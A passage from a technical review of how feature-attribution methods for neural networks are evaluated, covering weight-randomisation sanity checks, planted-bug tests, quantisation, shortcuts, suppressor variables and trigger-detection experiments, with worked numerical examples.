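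When features are correlated, this protection mostly disappears. Suppose x₂ in the earlier copied-feature example has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁ instead of being an exact copy. Moving δ of the weight from x₁ to x₂ then adds only 2(1 − 0.99)δ² to the error. For the same added error of 0.01, the network can move 0.7 of the weight, and the resulting weights (0.3, 0.7) rank the wrong feature first. Real data usually has many correlated features, so we should expect accuracy to be a poorer guide there than in *ChaosMining*, even without counting networks that are accurate for unintended reasons.

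Poor accuracy is a good reason to doubt that an attribution shows which features matter in the data, but not to doubt that it shows which features the model uses.

High accuracy is weaker evidence, because these studies compare networks that range from barely trained to nearly perfect, while someone choosing a network to use compares several good ones. If accuracy and precision had a correlation of 0.9 across a wide range of networks, and precision had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, precision would still vary with a standard deviation of about 9 points among networks with the same accuracy. Among networks whose accuracies spread a tenth as widely, the correlation would fall to about 0.2, assuming a straight-line relationship with even scatter. Similarly, when Apicella and colleagues kept only their most accurate image networks, the attributions agreed no better than before.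 Precision is also an average over many inputs, so even when a network has a good score, the wrong features can rank highest for the input someone needs explained.

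## Networks with randomised, damaged or compressed weights

Damage or compression can also change a network's weights after training. Attributions should stay the same after such changes only in some cases.

Suppose a network computes 3x₁ + x₂. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the right attribution is (3, 1). If damage swaps the two weights, the network computes x₁ + 3x₂. The output at this input is still 4, but the right attribution is now (1, 3), so a method that still returned (3, 1) would be wrong even though its result was stable.

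In other cases the weights change a lot but the attribution should not. If a ReLU unit multiplies its input by 2 and passes the result on with a weight of 3, replacing these weights with 20 and 0.3 does not change any output. An attribution should therefore depend only on the function that the network computes.

Write f for the original network, f′ for the changed one, and E for the method error A − R. Then

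A(f′) − A(f) = [R(f′) − R(f)] + [E(f′) − E(f)].

Researchers can measure the left side. The bracket R(f′) − R(f) is the change that a correct method would show, and the other bracket is the change in the method's error. For networks that nobody built by hand, both are usually unknown.

### The parameter-randomisation test

One way to test attribution methods is to damage the network so badly that the right attribution almost has to change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and looked for methods whose maps stayed the same.

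1. They compute the attribution of an image on the trained network.
2. They replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the attribution of the same image again.
3. They move down one layer at a time, leaving the layers above random, until the whole network is random.
4. After each step they compare the new map with the original by rank correlation (with and without the signs of the scores), by structural similarity and by a measure that compares the directions of edges in the two maps.
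5. In a separate run, they randomise one layer at a time and keep all the others trained, which shows the layers a method depends on.

They did this with Inception v3, an ImageNet network, in 17 steps, and with smaller networks for digits and clothes.

| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs changed almost at once, but the object's shape stayed visible |
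| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation) | Almost no change |

Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on how similarity is measured. On Inception v3, its maps stayed about as close to the originals, by structural similarity, as the maps from the two methods that failed.

The mixed result for Integrated Gradients comes from multiplying by the input. For a picture of eight pixels, four black (0) and four white (1), two unrelated networks might have gradients of (2, 1, −1, −2) and (1, −2, 2, −1) at the white pixels. Multiplying by the input sets the black pixels to zero in both maps, so a person who looks only at brightness sees the same white shape in each. The rank correlation between the maps is 0 when signs are kept and 0.78 when they are ignored.

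Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the training data. They shuffled the labels and trained networks to memorise over 95% of them, so the networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake the Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate ones.

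The maps that failed closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no network. A tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a picture, applies ReLU and adds up the results shows where the edges can come from. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLU units around it are on. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is too, but at an edge the pattern changes. Edges therefore show up even if the filter is random, so a map that traces an object neatly is poor evidence that a network has learned anything about it.

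### Why some methods ignore the upper layers

Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that alter backpropagation, the backward pass that normally computes the gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another of these methods, passes the output score back through the network and divides each unit's share among the units that fed it. A popular version of LRP counts only positive contributions.

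Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) show in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that four such methods share what they call a negative filtering rule. In the backward pass, each method drops terms that would make the result agree less with the activations of the layer below.

In a network with one hidden layer, let unit i have the weight vector wᵢ and the output weight vᵢ. ReLU switches off every unit whose weight vector points away from the input x, so the weight vectors of the active units all have a positive dot product with x. The gradient is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the active units. If the weights are random, vᵢ is negative as often as positive, so the terms tend to cancel. Guided backpropagation keeps only the terms with positive vᵢ, so their components along x add up, and the sum of many such terms points roughly along x. Zheng and colleagues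 prove that with enough random hidden units, all methods with a negative filtering rule return approximately the input, up to scale.

A small example has x = (2, 1) and four active units with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| Output weights | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

Changing the output weights is the same as randomising the top layer. It turns the gradient by a right angle, while the guided maps keep a cosine similarity of 0.95. (With so few units, other output weights can come out less neatly. The theorem assumes a very wide layer.)

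For LRP, Zheng and colleagues recount an earlier explanation by Sixt and colleagues. If only positive contributions count, every layer multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices gives nearly the same result whatever the starting scores. Suppose each layer turns the scores (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). After three layers, (1, 0) becomes (14, 13) and (0, 1) becomes (13, 14). The upper layers determine the starting scores, so they have little effect on the result three layers later.

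The 2025 theorem covers only random weights and a single hidden layer. Zheng and colleagues rely on experiments for trained networks, and they draw a more favourable conclusion about these maps than Adebayo and colleagues did. In their view, the maps represent the input information that the network used for its decision, and it is a mistake to read them as scores. They may be right, but someone who asks which pixels made the network answer "cat" rather than "dog" needs information from the upper layers, where the answer forms.

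### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the original tasks were unsuitable. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should use the digit and a random network also responds to it. If the two networks' saliency maps look alike, the image's content may be the reason.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on something that a random one would not be expected to single out. In one, half the digits lack their bottom half and the network has to detect them. In another, some digit images also contain a rectangle or a circle, and one network is trained to identify the digit and another the added shape. In a third, each image joins two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label. On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave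 visibly different maps for trained and random networks, and the trained networks' maps highlighted the correct object.

This shows that guided backpropagation isn't just an edge detector. But the comparisons are between whole networks that differ in both their lower and upper layers, and Yona and Greenfeld say they tailored the tasks so that the early layers would differ. A narrower criticism still stands, that the method ignores the upper layers when the lower ones stay the same. Their experiments, which they judged by eye on a few examples, don't test this.

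### Similarity measures and surviving information

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that an attribution should depend on the network's weights, but argue that the randomisation test can't rank methods. They noticed that guided backpropagation and LRP do badly on this test but beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients when researchers blur the highest-scoring regions and measure how much the output falls.

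The similarity measure is part of the problem with weight-randomisation tests. Structural similarity is close to zero when two maps are unrelated, because their covariance is then zero. A method that returned new random numbers each time would therefore get close to the best possible score. Gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise.

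Randomising layers also does less damage to a network than it appears to. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16, an ImageNet network, and randomised everything from layer 12 up. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can either, so a correct attribution gives the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, skip connections copy the signal past each block of layers. When the researchers randomised one layer in such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores. A correct map should therefore stay much the same, which would lower its result on the test.

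*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method that explains why a network places two inputs close together or far apart. Shuffling the weights of any one of the first three layers cut the correlation with the original explanation map to about 0.1, but shuffling the fourth layer left it at 0.92. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the method missed what the fourth layer does or the shuffle barely affected the distance being explained.

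These objections are strong against rankings but weaker against the original verdict on guided backpropagation. The surviving information explains why a map should keep some of its shape, but not why it should hardly change when the network's answers have become random. The good results under blurring are also inconclusive, because most trained networks use the main object in a photograph, so a map that outlines the object will do well on almost any of them.

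Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs.

- Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test") averages the attributions of many noisy copies of the input before comparing the networks, so that noise in the maps counts for less.
- Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of maps. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the attribution becomes.

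*Fixing What Is Broken* (2024), an early draft of this work, defines complexity by sorting the scores into 100 bins and computing the entropy −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of scores in bin k. The entropy is 0 when all of a map's scores fall into one bin, and log 100, or about 4.6, when they spread evenly over the bins. The draft also proposes randomising layer by layer from the input side, so that no learned features reach the layers above. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), the workshop version, reports that both variants made the test more reliable.

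Entropy also has a weakness, because it ignores where the scores are. If randomising the network turned the map upside down, the entropy would stay the same even though the attribution had clearly changed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the older design. It randomises from the top and ignores signs when it compares maps, two of the choices that critics had questioned.

### Debugging tests with four faults

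An attribution method whose output changes when the weights are randomised may still be useless for finding a fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four faults and checked whether attributions revealed them. For most of the tests, they used a small network that distinguishes birds from dogs with 94% accuracy.

| Fault | How the researchers planted it | Effect on attributions |
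|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | All birds on sky, all dogs on bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | 10% of the training labels flipped | Maps of mislabelled images hardly changed |
| Re-initialised weights | VGG-16 randomised from the top down | Methods that alter backpropagation and keep positive terms hardly changed |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Pictures of clothes given to networks trained on digits, animals or ImageNet | Maps looked similar, but the ranking of pixels was unrelated |

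The evidence that these methods correctly credit the background is weaker than it looks. When the researchers compared each map with a mask that put all the credit on the background, most methods had a structural similarity between 0.44 and 0.70. With a softer mask, weighted by the method's own map of the empty background, the similarities rose to between 0.78 and 0.98. VarGrad, which records how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the input, scored 0.98 with the softer mask and 0.075 with the strict one. Because the softer mask is made from the method's own output, comparing a map with it partly tests whether the method's maps are consistent with each other. Zhou and colleagues' objection, that the network may also have used the animals, applies to both masks.

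To test the effect of wrong labels, the researchers compared two attribution maps of the same training image, one from a network trained on it with the correct label and one from a network trained on it with the wrong label. The structural similarity between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method. The researchers conclude that attributions may not help to find mislabelled examples, which seems right in practice.

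The attributions may still have been right. A network that classified every image correctly would match 90% of the altered set of labels. This one reached 93.2% on its training images, so if that figure was measured against the altered set, the network had learned at least 32% of the wrong labels, but perhaps not many more. Where it hadn't learned the wrong label, there was no reason for its map to change. Even where it had, it may have relied on the same beak but counted it as evidence in the opposite direction, which a map without signs can't show.

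On the unfamiliar inputs, the maps again matched more closely in appearance than in ranking. For the plain gradient, the structural similarity between the right network's maps and the wrong networks' maps was between 0.57 and 0.70, while the rank correlation was within 0.003 of zero. For guided backpropagation, the structural similarity was about 0.8 throughout, and the rank correlation was up to 0.51.

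The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. When the maps showed the gradient, the median rating was 4 for a sound network, 2 for one that relied on backgrounds and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. Participants mostly rejected the faulty networks because the predicted breeds were wrong, and seldom because of the maps. They were least sure about the network that relied on backgrounds. Many noticed that its maps highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. As Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge, most people can check a dog's breed for themselves, so people might rely more on the maps in an unfamiliar task.

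### Compressed image classifiers

Researchers randomise weights and plant bugs in experiments, but engineers also damage weights deliberately when they compress a network for practical use. Trained networks usually store each weight as a 32-bit number. Quantisation compresses a network by using fewer bits per weight. With 8 bits, each weight can take 256 possible values, and with 4 bits it can take 16.

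In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (July 2026), Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman measured how quantising a network's weights affects its attributions. They fine-tuned five standard image networks on two tasks, telling pizza from steak and bikes from bicycles, and then quantised the weights without retraining. They reported that accuracy fell only marginally. They compared the Grad-CAM and LIME maps of the quantised networks with those of the full-precision originals.

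They also measured each network's average confidence as they blacked out pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones (deletion), and as they added pixels to a blurred copy of the image in the same order (insertion). A good map gives a low value for deletion and a high one for insertion. The table's last column shows insertion minus deletion for LIME at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits.

| Network | Grad-CAM correlation with original, 8-bit / 4-bit | LIME correlation with original, 8-bit / 4-bit | LIME insertion minus deletion, full / 8-bit / 4-bit |
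|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.11 / 0.10 / 0.09 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.43 / 0.41 / 0.34 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.13 / 0.09 / 0.09 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.38 / 0.28 | 0.06 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.23 / 0.11 | 0.16 / 0.18 / 0.14 |

The architecture mattered more than the number of bits. DenseNet161's maps barely changed even at 4 bits, while EfficientNet-B0 had lost most of its LIME map by 8 bits. The top fifth of pixels in that map had an intersection over union with the original top fifth of 0.14 at 8 bits and 0.13 at 4 bits, compared with an average of about 0.11 for two random selections of that size. Rabbi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kerkouri and colleagues, which quantised networks during training and also found EfficientNet-B0 highly sensitive.

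Some of the change in LIME could be sampling noise, because LIME draws random masks and the paper reports no comparison of two runs on the same network. But Grad-CAM's maps also changed, and Grad-CAM doesn't use sampling. Lin and colleagues' bound implies that LIME scores computed with the same masks can't change much unless the network's outputs on masked images do. So if sampling isn't the cause, compression changed EfficientNet-B0's outputs on masked images much more than its accuracy suggests.

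Yet the deletion and insertion scores stayed close to those of the originals for most networks. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the new maps are still faithful to the compressed networks. In their view, the choice of precision depends on whether a user wants an explanation of the original network or of the one in use. A compressed copy is a different model, so its maps can differ from the original's and still be correct. If the original recognises a bicycle by its wheels and the copy by its frame, for example, both maps can be right. An auditor who approved the original because of its maps therefore still needs to audit the copy.

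Neither check tests whether an explanation is true to the data. Every bicycle in the pictures has both wheels and a frame, so both networks can be accurate, like the networks that split their weight differently between two copied features. A scientist who used EfficientNet-B0 to find out what distinguishes bicycles would get different answers at full precision and at 8 bits, with no drop in accuracy to suggest that one was wrong.

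The stable scores are also fairly weak evidence that the maps identify the pixels their own networks rely on. MobileNetV2 had a difference of only 0.06 at full precision, so its LIME map hardly separated important pixels from unimportant ones. A blurred picture keeps more information than a black one, which could give even a random map a positive difference. Scores that depend so little on the map will stay stable even when the map changes.

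Rabbi and colleagues separately examined images that the original network classified correctly and the compressed network got wrong. On these images, the two networks' Grad-CAM maps had average correlations between −0.63 and −0.05. The researchers infer that compression causes errors by making the network rely on other regions. That is plausible, but each map may explain its own network's answer, and those answers are opposite. With only two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so the correlation could be negative even if both networks used exactly the same regions.

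A compressed network can be trained to keep its maps. *qZACH-ViT* (July 2026) adds a penalty for the difference between the maps at low and at full precision, and adjusts the training step when this penalty conflicts with correct classification. Since training changes the network, the maps may agree because the compressed network uses the same regions as the original, but agreement alone can't show that. If the original's map was wrong, the method will preserve the error.

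### Explanations that language models write

Users can ask a language model to explain its own answers, which they can't do with an image classifier. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (January 2026), Wang, Feldhus and colleagues tested how three common quantisation methods affect such explanations in six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion weights. The models had to justify their answers in words or edit a text slightly so that their own answer would change. Because the model writes both kinds of explanation itself, the results don't carry over directly to scores computed from a network's gradients or outputs.

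The losses were moderate, with the quality of the explanations falling by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness by up to 3.9%. One of the faithfulness measures, CC-SHAP, uses attributions. It computes how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the written explanation, and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the two sets of contributions differ too much. Larger models lost less faithfulness. In a study with 48 people, ratings of trustworthiness and coherence fell by up to 8.5%.

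Compression didn't always make explanations worse. On one dataset, a 4-bit version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen model wrote explanations closer to the human ones than the full-precision model did (−6.61 against −7.68; higher is better). But this score measures plausibility, and a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer. No quantisation method was best for accuracy, explanation quality and faithfulness at once, so Wang and colleagues recommend checking the explanations again for each intended use.

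## Accurate networks that rely on unintended features

A network can be fully trained, undamaged and accurate, and still depend on features that have nothing to do with the outcome. An attribution that correctly shows this describes the model accurately but is misleading as a guide to which features are related to the outcome in the data. A more accurate attribution method wouldn't help, because the error is in the network.

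### Redundant features

In the earlier example with a copied feature, every pair of weights (a, 1 − a) predicts the outcome perfectly, and the random starting weights determine a. Engineers often add a small penalty on large weights, which removes the randomness but makes the choice of a depend on something equally irrelevant.

A penalty on the squared weights, a² + (1 − a)², is smallest at a = ½, so the two features share the credit equally. Suppose someone records the second feature in different units, so that x₂ = 2x₁. Perfect predictions then require w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, and the weights with the smallest sum of squares are (0.2, 0.4). The attribution at the input (1, 2), with a baseline of zeros, is (0.2, 0.8). The Lasso, which penalises absolute values, gives the weights (0, 0.5) and so assigns all the credit to x₂. The change of units changes the explanation but none of the predictions, and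 x₁ alone determines the outcome in both cases.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that a penalty may select a model without showing that it is the true one. Here, only data in which x₁ and x₂ differ could show which model is true.

This is an example of underspecification, where the data and the training procedure do not determine which of many equally good models will result. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat it as a general problem for the field in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) study its effect on explanations, which they call explanatory multiplicity. They report that models that solve a task nearly equally well can have inconsistent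 and even contradictory explanations. For example, with the copied feature, the weights (2, −1) also sum to 1 and predict perfectly, but x₂ counts against the outcome instead of for it.

One way to deal with this multiplicity is to combine models into an ensemble. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) finds that the explanations of ensembles agree more closely than those of single models, though in the copied-feature example the average is still wrong. Another way, used by Marx and colleagues (2022) in *But Are You Sure?*, is to construct a set of explanations that contains the true model's explanation with high probability. A set is less convenient than a single answer, but it doesn't hide the ambiguity. With copied features, it would have to include both (1, 0) and (0, 1), since both fit the data.

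The attribution of the individual network is still useful to an auditor. Suppose the sensor for x₂ fails and reads 0 when x₁ is 1. A network with weights (0.9, 0.1) outputs 0.9, which is nearly right, while one with weights (0.1, 0.9) outputs 0.1.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe several cases from earlier research. One network, trained to detect hip fractures, relied on the type of scanner that took the X-ray. Another used snow in the background to recognise wolves.

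Chance may decide which of several redundant features a network uses, but training can favour a shortcut over the intended feature. For example, let the label y be 1 or −1. A medical sign m equals y plus normally distributed noise of variance 1, and a hospital's stamp t matches the label in 95% of images. The linear model with the smallest squared error is approximately 0.16m + 0.76t, so the stamp has nearly five times the weight of the medical sign.

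This model classifies 95% of the images correctly, whereas using the medical sign alone would give 84%. At another hospital, where the stamp is unrelated to the diagnosis, the model's accuracy falls to 50%, while using the medical sign alone would still give 84%.

Test images from the first hospital would not reveal the problem. Retraining would not reveal it either, because every run on this data moves towards the same weights, so the attributions would agree across seeds. An attribution that assigns most of the prediction to the stamp is correct about the model, but someone still has to know that a stamp is not a medical sign. Adebayo and colleagues likewise say that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires subject expertise.

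### Suppressor variables

A feature can also improve predictions without being related to the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose we want to predict s from x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is a disturbance independent of s. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. Its weights on x₁ and x₂ are equal in size, although x₂ alone contains no information about s. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

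If s = 2 and d = 3, the input is (5, 3) and the output is 2. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the attributions (5, −3). If s = 2 and d = 0, it gives (2, 0). The target and the output are the same in both cases, and the attributions differ only because of the disturbance d.

Suppressors can easily arise in real data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. Lighting could play a similar role in photographs.

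Both parts of the earlier formula for the total error are zero here, because the model x₁ − x₂ is the best possible predictor and the scores describe it exactly. But this predictor uses a feature unrelated to the target.

Longer training can therefore make an attribution less true to the data. Suppose s and d each have variance 1, and gradient descent on the mean squared error starts with both weights at zero. After two steps of size 0.1, the weights are (0.32, −0.04), so the weight on x₂ is an eighth the size of the weight on x₁. When training finishes, the two weights are equal in size.

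### The argument of Haufe and colleagues

Haufe and colleagues say that an attribution method has the statistical association property if every feature to which it gives nonzero importance is statistically associated with the target. They argue that people assume this property whenever they use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, discover relationships in data or choose what to change in the world.

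A two-feature classification problem shows that popular methods lack the property. Let y be 1 or −1, and let x₁ = y + h₁ and x₂ = h₂, where the noise terms h₁ and h₂ are independent of y but have correlation c with each other. If their standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, the weights of the best linear classifier are in the ratio 1 to −cσ₁/σ₂. With c = 0.5 and σ₁ ten times σ₂, the irrelevant feature x₂ gets five times as much weight as the relevant feature x₁, and this ratio has no upper limit.

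For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so it credits x₂. Haufe and colleagues collect proofs that LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP can credit it too. Observational Shapley values only partly avoid the problem. In the example with s and d, if both are normally distributed with variance 1, the expected output is x₁/2 given x₁ alone and 0 given x₂ alone. At the input (5, 3), the observational values are 2.25 for x₁ and −0.25 for x₂, while the interventional values are 5 and −3.

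Removing features to check an attribution doesn't expose the problem either. If we replace x₂ with its mean of zero, the model outputs s + d instead of s. Its predictions get worse, so the check appears to confirm that x₂ matters.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested attribution methods on artificial data that contained suppressors, and various methods failed to reject them. But according to the paper, the effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

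If x₁ stays at 5 and x₂ changes from 3 to 0, the output changes from 2 to 5, so one could argue that the model uses x₂ and that an attribution true to the model must credit it. Haufe and colleagues question what "using a feature" means in such cases. If the disturbance d increases by 1, both features increase by 1 and the output stays the same.

The reply is right about the model's inputs, and an engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails needs the score for x₂. But the score doesn't show that the disturbance affects the prediction, let alone the target. This distinction matters when auditing a hiring model. Suppose an aptitude test gives one group extra points for reasons unrelated to ability, and the model uses group membership to subtract them. An auditor who saw the weight on this protected attribute and had it removed would restore the group's unfair advantage in the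 predictions.

### A method for reducing false credit

For linear models, an older method called Pattern replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. In the example with s and d, if each has a variance of 1, the covariance with the output is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so Pattern gives (1, 0), as a scientist would want.

Gjølbye and colleagues extend this idea to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal.

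1. They fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, for instance with LIME.
2. They apply this linear model to the training examples and give more weight to examples close to the input.
3. They score each feature by its weighted covariance with the linear model's output, divided by the variance of that output plus a small constant for stability.

The tests of PatternLocal used images of simple block shapes on a noisy background. Smoothing the noise turned background pixels into suppressors, because neighbouring pixels then shared noise. The networks were at least 90% accurate. PatternLocal did better than the other attribution methods when the class depended on the combined signs of two shapes, and when the shapes moved and rotated.

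According to the abstract, PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods, but two simple edge filters did as well or better with smoothed noise and moving shapes. The filters failed on the brain scans shown with artificial lesions, where there were no clear edges to find. The researchers chose each method's settings by comparing its results with the known right answers. A user with real data doesn't have those answers, so the results may overstate how well the methods work in practice.

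Attributions based on covariance can also misrepresent which features a model uses. When x₁ and x₂ are exact copies with variance 1, Pattern gives (1, 1) for every choice of a, even when the model ignores x₂. In the hospital example, it gives the medical sign 1.0 and the stamp 0.9, so an auditor would not see that the model relies mostly on the stamp. PatternLocal uses the same principle, so it is better suited to rejecting suppressors than to finding redundant features or shortcuts.

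### Spurious signals that users do and don't know about

In 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attributions reveal a shortcut. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class, then added the same signal to new images from other classes. If the network switched its answer to the chosen class more than 85% of the time, they counted it as relying on the signal. They counted a network as normal if it changed its answer less than 10% of the time for every signal.

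The table shows results for the hospital tag in X-rays used to estimate bone age and in photographs of dogs. The researchers measured the structural similarity between each attribution map and an ideal map that put all the credit on the tag.

| Images | Method | Network that relied on the tag | Network that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
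| Bone age | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Bone age | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Dogs | Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Dogs | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods could find a visible tag, but they also seemed to highlight the tag when the network did not use it. For dogs, the gradient's map was closer to the ideal map for the normal network than for the faulty one. Some of this similarity may come from dark areas that the maps share. Even so, a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it. All the methods did poorly at revealing reliance on the blurred background.

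A user who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it. For such images, the researchers compared the maps of the faulty and normal networks. On the bone-age X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, so its maps would do little to help a user notice the fault. The similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, but this difference is hard to interpret because gradient maps also differ considerably between seeds, and a real user would have no normal network for comparison. The researchers conclude that none of the methods conclusively reveals an unknown signal.

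They also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers split the participants into two groups and warned only one about possible spurious signals.

For a network that relied on a spurious signal, the median rating in both groups was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The only participants who rejected it had received the warning and were using TCAV, a method that measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user supplies. Their median rating was 2. TCAV can test whether a network relies on a hospital tag only if someone already suspects the tag.

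### Planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) gave attribution methods an easier task, in which the feature to find was always in the image. They trained an ImageNet network to respond to planted triggers. For example, a smiley-face patch made it classify images as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. To plant the patches, they altered one in every 3,000 training images, and each patch covered about 8% of an image.

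The researchers then applied a set of attribution methods (the paper counts 16 but names 15) to two networks, using 100 images that contained patches. They measured the correlation between each attribution map and the area of the patch, and did the same for an edge detector as a comparison. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though saliency maps, LIME and three other removal-based methods did modestly better than it on average.

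The measure may have been unfair to some gradient methods. If all of a map's nonzero scores are inside the patch, but half are 1 and half are −1, its correlation with the patch is zero. The only gradient method that beat the edge detector on average was the saliency map, which normally ignores signs. Occlusion may also have benefited from the size of the patches. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features.

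They also tested feature synthesis methods. These methods don't need examples of the trigger, because they generate images that push the network strongly toward a given answer. The researchers showed the images to 1,000 people and asked them to choose the real trigger from eight options. Even with the best method, people chose correctly less than half the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The researchers warn that real faults may be harder to find, because networks tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly.

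### Building the explanation into training

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose designing the explanation before training the network. Their team at Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. Its developers include Julius Adebayo, who led the 2022 tests of spurious signals.

They change ordinary training in three main ways.

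- They label the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as topics and styles. The model's score for each possible output word is the sum of contributions from these concepts, plus a remainder that the model reports separately.
- They hide random words during training, so that the model learns to handle missing words. Removing a word to measure its importance then no longer produces an unfamiliar kind of input.
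- They add training penalties that keep the concepts close to their labels and limit how much of the prediction the remainder can carry.

Steerling-8B's developers claim that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. They also claim that their measures of interpretability improve as models get larger.

Madsen and colleagues cite the work of D'Amour and Brunet as a reason for their design. Different training runs still produce different weights, but every run uses the same list of concepts and the same methods for removing words and adding up contributions. This makes it clearer what a score means, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses the right features.

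In the copied-feature example, a flexible network trained with randomly hidden features would learn to predict the outcome from whichever copy remained. Removing either feature alone would then leave the output unchanged, so both would score zero. The scores would now agree across seeds, but x₁ would get no credit even though it alone determines the outcome.

A concept can also carry more information than its label suggests, which the developers call concept leakage. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" also contains information about gender. The concept's score can correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, even though the label only partly explains that effect. A harmless label could hide a shortcut in the same way.

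## Accurate networks whose attributions misreport what they use

When a network relies on a shortcut or a suppressor variable, a correct attribution identifies a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. A network can also use the right features while the attribution method assigns importance to others. This mismatch is the method error, A(f) − R(f), in the earlier formula, and it can be large even for a network that is almost never wrong.

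### The DiffROAR test

People who read gradients as attributions assume that pixels with larger gradients matter more for the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* using DiffROAR, an extension of the ROAR ("remove and retrain") test.

1. They train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of the input gradient.
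2. They make two copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top k% of each image's pixels and the other only the bottom k%. All other pixels become zero.
3. They train a new network of the same architecture on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images with the same kind of masking.
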